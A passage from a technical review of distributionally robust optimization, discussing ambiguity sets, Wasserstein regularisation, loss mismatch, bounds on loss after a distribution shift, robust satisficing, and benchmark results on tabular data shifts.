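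In a limited family, such as linear classifiers, a steeper loss can move the decision boundary. This can help if the cases with high losses come from a rare group that will become common. But those cases may instead be outliers or have wrong labels, and the boundary then moves towards them. Hu and colleagues conclude that the steeper loss does more harm than good in classification.

### Limiting the shift to groups

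Their remedy is to replace free reweighting with mixtures of known groups, inside a divergence ball on the group weights. The designer forms the groups from the training cases, for instance by class, by subtype or by where someone collected them. With Pearson's χ² and a radius that is not too large, the certificate is

average error + √r × (standard deviation of the error rates across groups).

A classifier's worst-case error now depends on how its errors are spread as well as how many there are. Suppose 80 per cent of cases belong to a common group and 20 per cent to a rare one. An uneven classifier has an error of 2 per cent in the common group and 22 per cent in the rare one, which averages 6 per cent, while an even classifier has an error of 7 per cent in both. The standard deviation is 8 percentage points for the uneven classifier and zero for the even one. At a radius of 0.25, the rare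 group can grow to 40 per cent of cases, which raises the uneven classifier's worst-case error to 10 per cent and leaves the even classifier's at 7 per cent. The robust choice switches from the uneven classifier to the even one at a radius of about 0.016.

Hu and colleagues tested linear models on eight data sets with a KL radius of 0.5. They defined the groups by class on all eight, and also by subtype on four. They measured each classifier's error on held-out cases, both unweighted and under the worst mix of groups within the same radius. The table shows some of the average errors over 50 random splits.

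| Data and groups | Ordinary training, baseline | Group-based DRO, baseline | Ordinary training, worst mix | Free reweighting, worst mix | Group-based DRO, worst mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, classes | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Blood donation, classes | 22.4% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Phishing websites, classes | 6.1% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Satellite images, classes | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
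| Letters, subtypes | 17.5% | 34.2% | 52.1% | 60.1% | 43.0% |

Free reweighting had a higher baseline error than ordinary training in all 12 comparisons, and a higher worst-mix error in nine. Group-based DRO had a lower worst-mix error than ordinary training in 11 of the 12, all except satellite images grouped by class. Its baseline error was usually higher, though, and almost double for the letters. These tests favour the group-based method because they simulate exactly the shift it was trained for, with the same groups and radius. They still show that the radius can change the decisions when the shift is limited to groups, which it cannot do under free reweighting with the 0–1 loss.

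### Wasserstein balls and linear classifiers

Cases can move in a Wasserstein ball, so a classifier's worst case depends on how it treats points near the training cases as well as the cases themselves. The effect on training is simple for a linear classifier, whose score is w·x + b. Suppose the answers stay fixed and the inputs may move by an average distance of up to r. Moving an input by Δ changes the score by at most ‖w‖\* · ‖Δ‖, where ‖·‖\* is the dual of the norm that measures the move. For straight-line distance, ‖w‖\* is the length of w.

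The hinge loss rises by at most 1 for each unit by which the margin falls, so the average loss can rise by at most r‖w‖\*. To show that it can come arbitrarily close to this, take a small share s of the probability at one case and move it a distance r/s in the direction that lowers its margin fastest. The margin falls by r‖w‖\*/s. The loss may stay at zero for the first part of the move, but this reduces the rise in the average loss only by s times a fixed amount, which vanishes as s shrinks. The certificate is therefore

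average hinge loss on the sample + r · ‖w‖\*.

Minimising this is ordinary training with a penalty on large weights, called regularisation. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) equates the radius with the penalty's coefficient, and also covers logistic regression. The norm used to measure the distance between inputs affects which features the classifier uses. For example, if the distance is the largest change in any one feature, the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero.

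The formula holds only under certain conditions, and other sets and losses give other penalties. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) treats convex margin losses and also lets labels change, where each change adds κ to the distance. It shows that the robust problem becomes a finite convex one if the loss is piecewise linear, or if its slope is bounded and inputs can move anywhere. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) gives the certificate as (√(average squared hinge loss) + r‖w‖\*)² when the loss is the squared hinge and the ball limits the root-mean-square distance. *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations* (2024) extends such equivalences to some nonlinear classification losses. In *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025), the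 penalty is the distance from w to the nearest of a set of reference weights that express prior knowledge, so a larger radius pulls the classifier towards that set instead of towards zero.

Two small examples show what the penalty does. In both, the classifier sees one number x for each request.

In the simpler example, half the requests are harmless with x = 0 and half are harmful with x = 2. With the logistic loss, the boundary stays at x = 1 for every radius below 0.5, but w shrinks as the radius grows. The best value is w = ln((1 − r)/r), which gives harmful requests a predicted chance of harm of 1 − r. That chance is 99 per cent at a radius of 0.01 and 70 per cent at 0.3. At a radius of 0.5, w reaches zero and the classifier no longer separates the two groups.

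Now suppose that a fifth of the harmful requests are harder to recognise. Half of all requests are still harmless with x = 0, but 40 per cent are harmful with x = 2 and 10 per cent are harmful with x = 0.5. Training uses the hinge loss. The last column of the table gives the lowest worst-case error that any boundary can achieve.

| Radius | Boundary after training | w | Baseline error | Worst-case error | Lowest possible |
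|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.04 | 0.25 | 4 | 0% | 16% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 40% | 40% |

The boundary jumps once, at a radius of 0.05. Separating the difficult requests from the harmless ones requires a steep score, and above this radius the penalty on steepness outweighs the benefit of separating them. The robust classifier therefore gets every difficult request wrong at baseline. Between radii of 0.05 and 0.85 the classifier does not change, although its certificate keeps rising.

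### Worst-case error as mass near the boundary

The worst-case error in the table follows from a rule that Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) derived for the 0–1 loss in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*. The rule uses each training case's distance to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, which is zero for cases it already gets wrong. As at the gate's threshold, the worst distribution moves cases just across the boundary, nearest first, until the average distance moved across all cases reaches r. The worst-case error is the share of cases that are then wrong. With the boundary at 0.25, harmless requests and difficult harmful ones are both 0.25 away, so each 0.01 of radius adds 4 percentage points of error. With the boundary at 1, it adds only 1 point.

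The best classifier for this error depends on the size of the radius. Ho-Nguyen and Wright show that at very small radii it is the maximum-margin classifier, which has the largest distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified case among the classifiers with the fewest errors. If γ is this distance and there are n equally weighted cases, the result holds for any radius below γ/n. With 10,000 cases and a distance of 0.5, the radius has to be below 0.00005. At larger radii, the best classifier maximises the average distance to an error over the cases closest to one. The fraction of cases included in this average equals the certificate. The best classifier may then misclassify a few cases to keep many others further from the boundary, as the classifier in the example does.

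For linear classifiers, minimising the worst-case 0–1 error over a Wasserstein ball of radius r is the same as minimising the ramp loss plus r‖w‖\*. The ramp loss is the hinge loss capped at 1, so a mislabelled case far from the boundary cannot count for more than any other error. A divergence ball with a surrogate loss instead increases the influence of such outliers.

Ho-Nguyen and Wright tested a smoothed version on 10,000 random points in ten dimensions, where they knew the true boundary. They varied the penalty over a range equivalent to radii from about 0.004 to 1.7. The radius mostly rescaled the scores: the length of w fell from 3.7 to 0.17, a factor of 22, while the angle between the learned boundary and the true one grew only from about 0.7 to 3 degrees. When 10 to 40 per cent of the points had wrong labels and the penalty was fixed, the boundary learned with the ramp loss was off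 by about 2 to 7 degrees, and the one learned with the hinge loss by 4 to 11.

When a classifier can take any form, a small radius may not change any of the labels it gives the training cases. Chen and Xie, in *Distributionally Robust Universal Classification*, study a version in which cases can only move to inputs in the sample. If the radius is at most 1/n of the smallest distance between two training inputs, the only optimal rule gives every case its observed label. If the radius is at least κ, the distance assigned to changing a label, the certificate is 100 per cent for every rule, so it cannot be used to choose between them.

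### When the surrogate loss ranks classifiers wrongly

At a radius of 0.04 in the example, training with the hinge loss keeps the boundary at 0.25, where the worst-case error is 16 per cent. Moving the boundary to 1 would reduce that error to 14 per cent. Training still minimises the worst-case hinge loss correctly, because that loss is lower at 0.25 than at 1.

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that the only losses that avoid such reversals for all data, radii and classifiers are positive multiples of the 0–1 loss, plus an optional term that depends only on the label. Cross-entropy and the logistic, hinge and exponential losses don't qualify, because they can take different values for confident and hesitant correct decisions.

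The reversal can be extreme. For any positive radius, Le and colleagues construct data on which a classifier with a worst-case error close to 100 per cent has a lower worst-case cross-entropy than one whose worst-case error is zero. For example, a sample might contain 100 harmful requests that lie very far apart. One classifier puts the chance of harm at 50.1 per cent for every possible input, so it is always right, wherever the requests move. Its loss is 0.691. Another puts the chance at almost 100 per cent for one request and exactly 50 per cent for the other 99, which counts as an error on each of them. Its average loss is 0.686, and a small radius cannot raise it much.

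A trained classifier would rarely look like either of these. Le and colleagues also compared a trained image classifier with eight others on the CIFAR-10 photographs, using search methods that give lower bounds on the worst-case loss. One of the eight had both higher worst-case accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the reference under all three Wasserstein distances they used. The two measures can therefore rank ordinary trained networks in opposite orders, though the near-total reversals in their experiments came from images they had selected to produce them. A designer who wants to compare classifiers by worst-case error has to estimate that error directly.

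### Large networks that fit every training case

Large neural networks can often fit all their training cases almost perfectly. If no training case has a loss above 0.01, no reweighting of those cases has an average loss above 0.01. The certificate of an f-divergence ball around the sample is then at most 0.01 at every radius, even if the network does badly on new cases from a rare group. The same bound holds for mixtures of the groups in the training data, since each group's average training loss is also at most 0.01.

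The logistic loss never reaches exactly zero, so reweighting still has some effect, but it fades as training continues. Take one harmless case at x = 0 and one harmful case at x = 2, and give the harmful case k times the weight of the harmless one. For a large fixed w, the best boundary is approximately

1 − ln(k)/(2w).

With k = 5, the boundary moves by 0.16 when w = 5 and by 0.016 when w = 50. Training without a penalty keeps increasing w, so the boundary returns to the midpoint whatever the case weights. With a squared loss, the case weights can lose their effect on the trained classifier. A linear model that starts from zero and trains by gradient descent can reach only one of the solutions that fit all the cases exactly, so the weights change only the path to that solution.

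*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) reports this problem with group DRO, which minimises the highest average loss among known groups. The networks fitted every group in the training data, so errors on rare groups appeared only on new cases. Group DRO clearly improved accuracy on the worst group only when combined with early stopping or a much stronger penalty than usual on the network's weights. Both measures leave some training loss in each group, so the weighting of the groups still matters.

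In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) gave a theoretical analysis of a broad class of methods that keep reweighting the cases during training. In sufficiently large models, these methods give results close to those of ordinary training, even with a small penalty that leaves the fit to the training cases almost intact.

A Wasserstein ball can still change the trained network, because it can move a case to a nearby input that the network gets wrong. The resulting penalty has no exact formula for networks, as it does for linear classifiers, but *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) approximates it for smooth models as the radius times a norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. This norm measures how quickly the loss rises as the cases move. A network can have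 a low loss on every training case and still be very sensitive to such changes.

The table summarizes these results. "Decision" here means the choice of the likelier answer. The decisions of a gate with a fixed threshold can also change when the scores change but the likelier answer stays the same.

| Ambiguity set | Loss | Model class | What a larger radius changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-divergence ball, free reweighting | 0–1 | Any | Only the certificate, until it reaches 100% |
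| f-divergence ball, free reweighting | Unequal costs for the two mistakes | Any | The decision can change, even at a small radius |
| f-divergence ball, free reweighting | Logistic, hinge, exponential or cross-entropy | All functions, known baseline distribution | The scores; some robust solution keeps the baseline decisions |
| f-divergence ball, free reweighting | The same losses | Limited, such as linear | The scores and possibly the decision, with more influence for outliers |
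| Reweighting of known groups | 0–1 or surrogate | Limited, such as linear | The decision, usually at the cost of a higher baseline error |
| Reweighting of cases or groups | Cross-entropy | Networks that fit every training case | Very little, unless training uses strong regularisation |
| Wasserstein ball, fixed answers | Logistic or hinge | Linear | The scores, and sometimes the decision |
| Wasserstein ball, fixed answers | 0–1 | Linear | The decision: maximum margin at very small radii, then possibly more baseline errors |
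| Wasserstein ball on the sampled inputs, very small radius | 0–1 | All functions | Only the certificate; every training case keeps its label |

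## How does error on the shifted inputs depend on the radius and the size of the shift?

A larger radius can change a classifier's decisions, but whether the new decisions are better depends on the target distribution. The gate with normally distributed scores had an exact formula for its false-accept rate. Rules trained on data rarely have such a formula, so theorists derive upper bounds on the target loss instead.

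Most older guarantees bound either the robust rule's excess loss on new baseline cases (its average loss minus that of the best available rule) or its excess worst-case loss over the ambiguity set. Neither is the loss on the distribution that the rule will meet. Li and colleagues also point out that these bounds only get looser as a Wasserstein radius grows. A designer who picked the radius with the lowest bound would always pick the smallest one available, however large the coming shift.

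### A bound on the target loss

Li and colleagues bound the excess target loss, which is the robust rule's average loss on the target distribution minus the lowest that any available rule achieves there. Let s be the Wasserstein distance between the baseline and target distributions, and r the radius. With a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent,

excess target loss ≤ L · max(0, s − r) + Λ(r) + (J_B − J_T) + sampling error.

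The first term in the theorem is L times the distance from the target distribution to the nearest distribution in the ball, where L is the fastest rate at which any available rule's loss can change as a case moves. This term therefore covers the part of the shift that lies outside the ball. When the shift s exceeds the radius r, the distance is s − r, because the ball contains a mixture that takes a share r/s of its probability from the target and the rest from the baseline.

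Λ(r), the penalty for robustness, is the amount by which the worst-case loss of the best baseline rule exceeds that rule's baseline loss. It is zero at r = 0 and cannot fall as r grows. J_B and J_T are the lowest average losses that any available rule achieves on the baseline and on the target. Their difference does not depend on the radius, and neither does the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

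If we ignore sampling error, any rule's target loss is at most its worst-case loss over the ball plus L · max(0, s − r), because the loss rises by at most L per unit of distance from the ball. The robust rule has the lowest worst-case loss, so its worst-case loss is at most J_B + Λ(r), the worst-case loss of the best baseline rule. Subtracting J_T gives the bound.

At r = 0 the first two terms reduce to L · s, the corresponding bound for ordinary training. As r grows, the first term falls and the penalty rises. The penalty Λ(r) grows by at most L per unit of radius, so the total cannot rise until r reaches s, and it cannot fall after that. The bound is therefore lowest when the radius equals the size of the shift, although other radii may give the same value.

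The theorem assumes that the cases lie in a bounded region, that the loss lies between 0 and some maximum M, and that the loss is Lipschitz with one finite constant L for every available rule. The logistic loss satisfies this if the inputs and weights are bounded. The 0–1 loss does not, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when a case crosses the decision boundary, however small the move. The theorem therefore gives no direct bound on an error rate or a false-accept rate. However, the hinge loss is never below the 0–1 loss, so an upper bound on the average hinge loss is also an upper bound on the error rate, though it may be loose.

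The sampling error can be large too. For DRO it includes a term of 72 · L · D/√n, where D is the greatest distance between two cases. The bound for ordinary training has no such term. With 10,000 training cases and L · D equal to 1, this term alone is 0.72, so the bound barely constrains a loss that cannot exceed 1. The formula is more useful for showing how the radius and the shift interact than for predicting a loss.

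### An example with one point

Li and colleagues illustrate the bound with a problem in which every baseline case has z = 1. The designer chooses a number x between 0 and 1, and the loss is |1 − xz|. Ordinary training gives x = 1, which has no loss on the baseline. Moving z changes the loss by at most x times the distance moved, so L is 1.

The worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball of radius r lowers z, and the worst-case loss of a choice x is

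(1 − x) + xr = 1 − (1 − r)x.

For every radius r below 1, this is lowest at x = 1, so the robust choice is the same as the ordinary one. Only the certificate, which equals r, has changed.

Suppose every target case has the value z = a, so the shift is s = |a − 1|. Both rules have a target loss of s. The bound for ordinary training is also s, while the robust bound is max(0, s − r) + r, which is the larger of s and r. With a radius of 0.5 and a shift of 0.2, the robust bound is 0.5 and the actual loss is 0.2. With the same radius and a shift of 2, the loss and both bounds are 2. The robust bound is never lower than the ordinary one in this example, because each unit of radius adds at least as much to the penalty as it subtracts from the first term.

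The robust choice changes abruptly at a radius of 1. Above that radius it is x = 0, whose loss is 1 whatever the value of z. Switching to x = 0 halves the target loss if the shift is 2 but doubles it if the shift is 0.5. The bound doesn't jump at this radius, because it is the larger of s and r on both sides.

### What a lower bound proves

The robust bound is lower than the ordinary one only if the penalty grows more slowly than L · r. Linear classifiers with the hinge loss can meet this condition. Suppose the available classifiers have weights of length up to 4, and the best one for the baseline has weights of length 2. L is then 4. A classifier's worst-case hinge loss grows by at most the length of its weights per unit of radius, so the penalty is at most 2r. With a shift of 0.1 and a matching radius, the ordinary bound allows the loss to rise by 0.4 and the robust bound allows it to rise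 by 0.2.

This does not show that the robust classifier does better, because the ordinary classifier has weights of length 2, so a shift of 0.1 cannot raise its loss by more than 0.2 either. The bound is tighter because it uses the slope of one particular classifier instead of the steepest slope in the whole family. More generally, the first step of the proof holds for any rule, including the best baseline rule, whose worst-case loss is J_B + Λ(r) by definition. If the designer knows the baseline distribution exactly, the ordinary rule therefore satisfies the same bound as the robust rule at every radius.

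A bound based on the robust rule's own worst-case loss could be lower, and a designer can estimate that loss from the training data. The bound would still be only an upper limit, so the rule with the smaller limit may have the higher loss on the actual target distribution.

### Stock for two products

Li and colleagues test robust rules on a simulated stock-ordering problem with two products. In the baseline, demand for each product is normal with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and the two demands have a correlation of 0.3. Each unsold unit costs 1, and each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2. The total order cannot exceed 105.

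Li and colleagues note that an ordinary Wasserstein ball would not help here, because DRO would then give the same order as ordinary training. They therefore use a ball that contains only normal distributions with the same spread and with means shifted by up to the radius r. In the test with a known direction, the true shift is 16 and the radius is 1/3, 2/3, 1, 2, 3 or 4 times that. They draw 50 directions in which demand rises mainly for product 1 and 50 in which it rises mainly for product 2.

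The plots show only the differences in loss from ordinary training, but the losses themselves can be calculated from the costs and distributions. The table gives them for the two extreme directions, in which demand rises for only one product, assuming that the designer knows the baseline means exactly.

| Radius | Order (product 1, product 2) | Loss without a shift | Loss if demand for product 1 rises by 16 | Loss if demand for product 2 rises by 16 |
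|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary) | 51, 52 | 6 | 47 | 73 |
| 5.3 | 52, 53 | 6 | 46 | 67 |
| 10.7 | 50, 55 | 8 | 52 | 59 |
| 16 | 48, 57 | 14 | 61 | 51 |
| 32 | 41, 64 | 42 | 90 | 38 |
| 48 | 34, 71 | 70 | 118 | 54 |
| 64 | 27, 78 | 99 | 147 | 83 |

The last two columns describe shifts of the same size, yet the best radius in the table is 5.3 for one and 32 for the other. The radius chosen from the bound would be 16 for both. The ordinary order takes up almost all the capacity, so the robust orders can do little except replace product 1 with product 2, whose shortages are more expensive. That helps if demand for product 2 rises, but if demand for product 1 rises, every radius in the table except the smallest does worse than the ordinary order.

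The sampled directions show the same pattern. When demand rises mainly for product 1, DRO with a small radius performs about as well as ordinary training, and sometimes slightly better, but it performs clearly worse at large radii. When demand rises mainly for product 2, DRO performs better than ordinary training unless the radius is far too large.

In another test, Li and colleagues set the radius equal to the true size of the shift and draw 500 directions at random, including some in which demand falls. DRO does better than ordinary training in some directions and worse in others, and its advantage tends to grow with the size of the shift. This may be because, as the table shows for a radius of 16, the robust order saves about 22 if demand for product 2 rises but loses only about 14 if demand for product 1 rises. These results depend on the unequal shortage costs and the tight capacity.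 The shift is also extreme, at eight standard deviations of demand.

### Fixing a tolerated loss instead of a radius

Robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou proposed in 2023, asks the designer for a tolerated baseline loss τ instead of a radius. It then looks for the rule with the smallest number k such that, for every distribution Q,

average loss under Q ≤ τ + k · (distance of Q from the sample).

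The number k is called the fragility. Suppose the lowest possible training loss is 0.20 and the designer tolerates 0.22. A rule with a fragility of 1 then has an average loss of at most 0.32 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.72 at a distance of 0.5. The guarantee covers shifts of any size because the method does not restrict them to a ball, but it weakens steadily as the shifts grow.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (Li, Xu and Zhan, 2024) gives an early bound on the target loss of robust satisficing rules, but that bound only loosens as the tolerance grows, so it could not show any benefit from robustness. In the 2026 bound by Li and colleagues, the terms that depend on the tolerance are k · s + ε, where ε is the tolerated loss minus the lowest training loss. A larger tolerance raises ε but can lower k, the loss per unit of distance, which is never above L. DRO instead reduces the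 distance that counts towards the bound.

In the one-point example, satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 gives x = 0.4. DRO can make this choice only at a radius of exactly 1, where all choices tie. With no shift, the loss is 0.6, compared with 0 for the ordinary choice. If z moves to 3, the loss is 0.2 instead of the ordinary choice's 2, and if z moves to −1, it is 1.4 instead of 2. But if z moves only to 0.5, the loss is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Satisficing can therefore reduce loss under large shifts in either direction but increase it under a small one.

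The two methods often choose from the same rules. For a linear model with a suitable Lipschitz loss, DRO penalises the length of the weights, as it does with the hinge loss, while satisficing picks the shortest weights whose average loss is at most τ. Li, Xu and Zhan show that each tolerance then corresponds to a radius that gives the same weights. In practice, the methods differ in which setting is easier to choose well with the information available.

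If the designer knows the size of the shift but not its direction, they can set the radius equal to that size, which makes the shift term in the DRO bound zero. For satisficing, Li and colleagues set the tolerated loss to the ordinary rule's worst-case loss over the same ball. This makes the two methods' penalties about equal in large samples, but the satisficing bound still contains k · s, so DRO's bound is lower. Across the 500 random directions, DRO also had lower target loss overall than satisficing, which did worse than ordinary training.

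Suppose instead that the designer knows the direction but has to guess the size. The guess determines a hypothetical target distribution. DRO uses the distance to it as the radius, and satisficing uses the ordinary rule's loss on it as the tolerated loss. DRO then pays for protection in every direction, so its penalty is at least as large as that of satisficing, apart from sampling error. Its shift term is also at least as large if

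guessed distance / true distance ≤ 1 − k/L.

With a fragility of L/2, for example, satisficing has the smaller bound whenever the guess is at most half the true distance. If the guess is correct or too high, the DRO shift term is zero and either method may have the smaller bound. When the known direction is also the worst one for the ordinary rule, however, DRO's extra protection is not wasted, and its bound is smaller unless the guess is much too low.

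The stock simulation roughly agrees with this. When demand rose mainly for product 2, satisficing could do better than DRO if the guess was far too low, and DRO did better if the guess was too high. But the satisficing results deserve some caution. If demand can rise without limit, every order has the same fragility, √34 (about 5.8), because each further unit of unmet demand adds the same loss whatever the designer ordered. Any order with a baseline loss below τ then solves the satisficing problem as Li and colleagues state it, so the result depends on how the software limits demand or chooses among the solutions.

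Li and colleagues also simulate ten stores that order stock in advance and can later move it between stores or place emergency orders at 30 per unit. Demand rises by 4 in a known direction. When the guessed size of the shift is below 4, both robust methods generally cost less than ordinary training, and satisficing costs less than DRO if the guess is far too low. When the guess is above 4, the result depends on the price of advance stock. At 5 per unit, DRO orders so much that it costs substantially more than the other two methods. At 20 per unit, it orders less and can cost less than satisficing.

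Li, Xu and Zhan measured how the target error changed with the radius in a simulated regression with two features. The weights changed from 2 and −1 in the baseline to 1.8 and −0.9 in the target, while the inputs kept the same distribution, so this is a relation shift. DRO had a lower squared error than ordinary training at radii below 0.24 and did best near 0.215, just below the point where the benefit disappeared. When they varied each method's setting within 15 per cent of its best value, the error reached 0.30 for DRO and 0.125 for satisficing.

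Li, Xu and Zhan conclude that satisficing needs less precise tuning. Since both methods produce the same weights here, the comparison is between two scales for the same adjustment, and 15 per cent of a radius need not correspond to 15 per cent of a tolerance. They chose the shift because it suited both methods. It shrank each weight by a tenth, and robust training also shrinks weights. If the shift had instead increased each weight by a tenth, shrinking the weights would have moved the model further from the target.

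In the same regression, satisficing did about as well as ordinary training when the weights shrank by less than 5 per cent, or slightly worse if the tolerance was large. It almost always did better when the weights shrank by more than 12.5 per cent.

### Small radii and variability

Even without a shift, a little robustness can make losses less variable at almost no cost in the average. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, study a version of DRO that charges for distance instead of limiting it. In terms of losses, the rule minimises the largest value, over all reweightings Q of the sample, of

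average loss under Q − D(Q, P)/δ,

where D is an f-divergence and P is the empirical distribution. A larger δ makes distant reweightings cheaper and the rule more cautious, so δ plays the part of the radius. For the KL divergence and a small δ, this largest value is approximately the average loss plus δ/2 times the variance of the loss. The rule therefore accepts a slightly higher average in return for a lower variance.

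A small δ reduces the variance while barely raising the average loss, because ordinary training has already minimised that average. Near a smooth minimum the average is almost flat, so moving the decision by an amount proportional to δ raises the average only in proportion to δ². The variance is generally not at its minimum there, and it falls in proportion to δ. With KL and a large sample, the average loss rises by cδ²/2 and the variance falls by 2cδ, where c depends on the problem. At δ = 0.1 the fall is 40 times the rise, although the two are in different units. In a KL ball of small radius ρ, δ is roughly √(2ρ/variance), so the variance falls in proportion to √ρ and the average loss rises in proportion to ρ.

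Gotoh and colleagues estimated both effects by repeatedly resampling real data sets. In a logistic regression on 569 breast-cancer cases, δ = 0.2 reduced the variance by about 33 per cent and improved the average log-likelihood by 1.1 per cent. At δ = 0.4 the average was about the same as with ordinary training, and the variance was almost 40 per cent lower. In a portfolio problem with ten assets and 50 months of returns, δ = 3 reduced the variance by 42 per cent and expected utility by only 0.07 per cent. No positive δ improved expected utility. The improvement in the regression comes from a small-sample effect that can raise or lower the average and disappears as the sample grows.

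The result requires a loss that is smooth and strictly convex in the decision, a small δ, a large sample, and new cases from the same distribution as the old ones. It therefore doesn't give the target loss after a shift, but it does help estimate how much a small shift could raise the average loss. The largest rise under a small KL reweighting grows with the square root of the variance of the loss, so a 33 per cent reduction in variance lowers the largest rise by about 18 per cent, and a 42 per cent reduction lowers it by about 24 per cent.

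The theory does not cover large values of δ. In the portfolio problem, the variance fell more slowly and the average worsened faster once δ exceeded about 5. A gate with a fixed false-accept limit does not even have an initial range where raising δ barely worsens the average, because its ordinary threshold sits at the limit instead of at the bottom of a smooth loss curve.

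## Do robustly trained classifiers make fewer errors on real shifted data?

Mostly they do not. In the largest comparisons, which use tables of survey, school, financial and medical records, robust classifiers make about as many errors after a real shift as ordinary ones. Some robust methods do make fewer errors in the group where a classifier performs worst, but they usually make more errors in other groups.

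### Which kinds of shift occur in tables

In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained ordinary and robust classifiers on tabular data, such as records of people's age, occupation and education. They tested them on natural shifts, which are differences between real populations rather than changes made by an experimenter. The November 2024 version covers five data sets and 60,000 configurations, each a method with one choice of settings. An August 2025 revision, with Wang as first author, covers eight data sets, 172 pairs of baseline and target, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. In both versions, relation shifts are the most common kind, and the robust methods do no better than ordinary ones.

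The kind of shift that has damaged a classifier can be hard to identify because baseline and target inputs may overlap only partly. *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, the slides of a 2024 talk by Namkoong, one of the study's authors, describes a method that compares the relation between inputs and answers only on inputs that both distributions contain. The method trains an extra classifier to distinguish baseline from target inputs. Inputs that this classifier cannot confidently assign to either group make up a shared distribution, and the method reweights the baseline and target cases to match it.

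Suppose a classifier's error rate is 18 per cent on the baseline and 30 per cent on the target. On the shared inputs, its error rate is 20 per cent with baseline answers and 28 per cent with target answers. Eight points of the 12-point rise therefore come from relation shift, the change in the relation between inputs and answers. Two more come from shared inputs being harder than baseline inputs overall, and the last two from target inputs that the baseline hardly contains.

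Namkoong recommends reweighting the baseline cases when most of the performance drop comes from harder inputs that both datasets share, and collecting and labelling new cases when most of it comes from unfamiliar inputs. If the relation between inputs and labels has changed, he recommends collecting new data or changing the variables that the classifier uses. DRO with an f-divergence ball only reweights existing cases, so it neither adds data nor changes the variables.

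Namkoong's slides report 169 pairs of baseline and target on which performance dropped significantly. Relation shifts were the main cause in 80 per cent of these pairs, but their share of all shifts may be different. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* examined 7,650 pairs and found that relation shifts are more prevalent in tables, whereas covariate shifts dominate in images. All 7,650 pairs come from three prediction tasks built on the American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, so bank or hospital records may differ.

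Missing variables explain at least some of these relation shifts. In one of Namkoong's examples, a model trained on Californians predicts outcomes in Puerto Rico without data on which languages people speak. The official languages differ, and the relation changes most in occupations that depend on language. Adding language as an input improved the model's performance in Puerto Rico. In another example, a model of employment trained in West Virginia did not use education, and the relation between its inputs and employment changed in Maryland. Leaving out language or education turns a change in the mix of languages or education levels from a covariate shift into a relation shift.

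### Model class and tuning

Namkoong also describes an analysis of 10,000 DRO models that related their performance on the target to training choices, including the model class, the type of distance, the radius, and whether the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training) were selected by average or worst-case performance. The analysis also accounted for the kind of shift and for differences between tasks and states. The tasks included predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and whether a low-income person who is not eligible for Medicare has public health insurance.

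Model class had by far the largest effect. Tree ensembles, which add up the predictions of many decision trees and are often trained with XGBoost or LightGBM, did much better than the alternatives. The effect of the ambiguity set varied between tasks. Liu and colleagues likewise conclude that the model class and how hyperparameters are chosen affect performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius does.

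The radius can affect individual targets even when its effect across many targets is small or inconsistent. In the stock-ordering simulation, for example, the best radius was six times as large when demand rose for product 2 as when it rose for product 1. Gains and losses from the same radius partly cancel when averaged over many such targets. A designer who did not know the direction of the coming shift would therefore have little reason to expect a larger radius to help.

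These findings also mean that a designer who gives up a tree ensemble to use DRO may lose more accuracy from the change of model than the robust objective can recover. Researchers commonly apply DRO to linear models and neural networks, which they can train by following the gradient of the robust loss. Comparing a robust network only with an ordinary network would not reveal this drop in accuracy.

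### The worst-case distribution and real states

Protection against the worst distribution in the ambiguity set may be of little use if real targets look nothing like it. Namkoong checks this with a DRO model trained on Californian data, comparing accuracy on the model's worst-case distribution with the accuracy of logistic regression models trained on each state. The worst-case distribution did not match the real targets, and accuracy on it was low even for California, the source of the DRO model's training data.

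This is less surprising because reweighting favours cases with high losses, whatever else they have in common. Other states differ from California in specific ways, such as their mix of industries, their rules on public insurance and the age of their residents. A Californian who earns a high income in a badly paid occupation receives more weight because the model is wrong about that person, even if no other state has more people like this. Sagawa and colleagues warned in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks* that general sets such as divergence balls can lead to overly pessimistic models, optimised for implausible distributions.

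Training XGBoost and LightGBM on the worst-case distribution of a KL ball improved the worst performance across 50 target states, but overall performance across those states dropped a lot. This trade-off could be acceptable to someone who has to guarantee a minimum standard in every state, but it means more errors for someone who will use the classifier in a typical state.

The tree models also differ from the model for which the weights were calculated. A case that a KL-robust model gets wrong may be easy for a tree ensemble, so the distribution may not be the worst one for the classifier trained on it. The experiment therefore tests whether the worst-case distribution is useful as training data, and tests DRO itself less directly.

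### Fifteen tasks in TableShift

An earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023), compared 19 methods, including DRO, on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. The tasks include predicting whether a hospital patient will develop sepsis within six hours, whether a borrower will repay a home-equity loan and whether an adult voted in a presidential election. The baseline and target data might differ in region, school, type of insurance or range of poverty.

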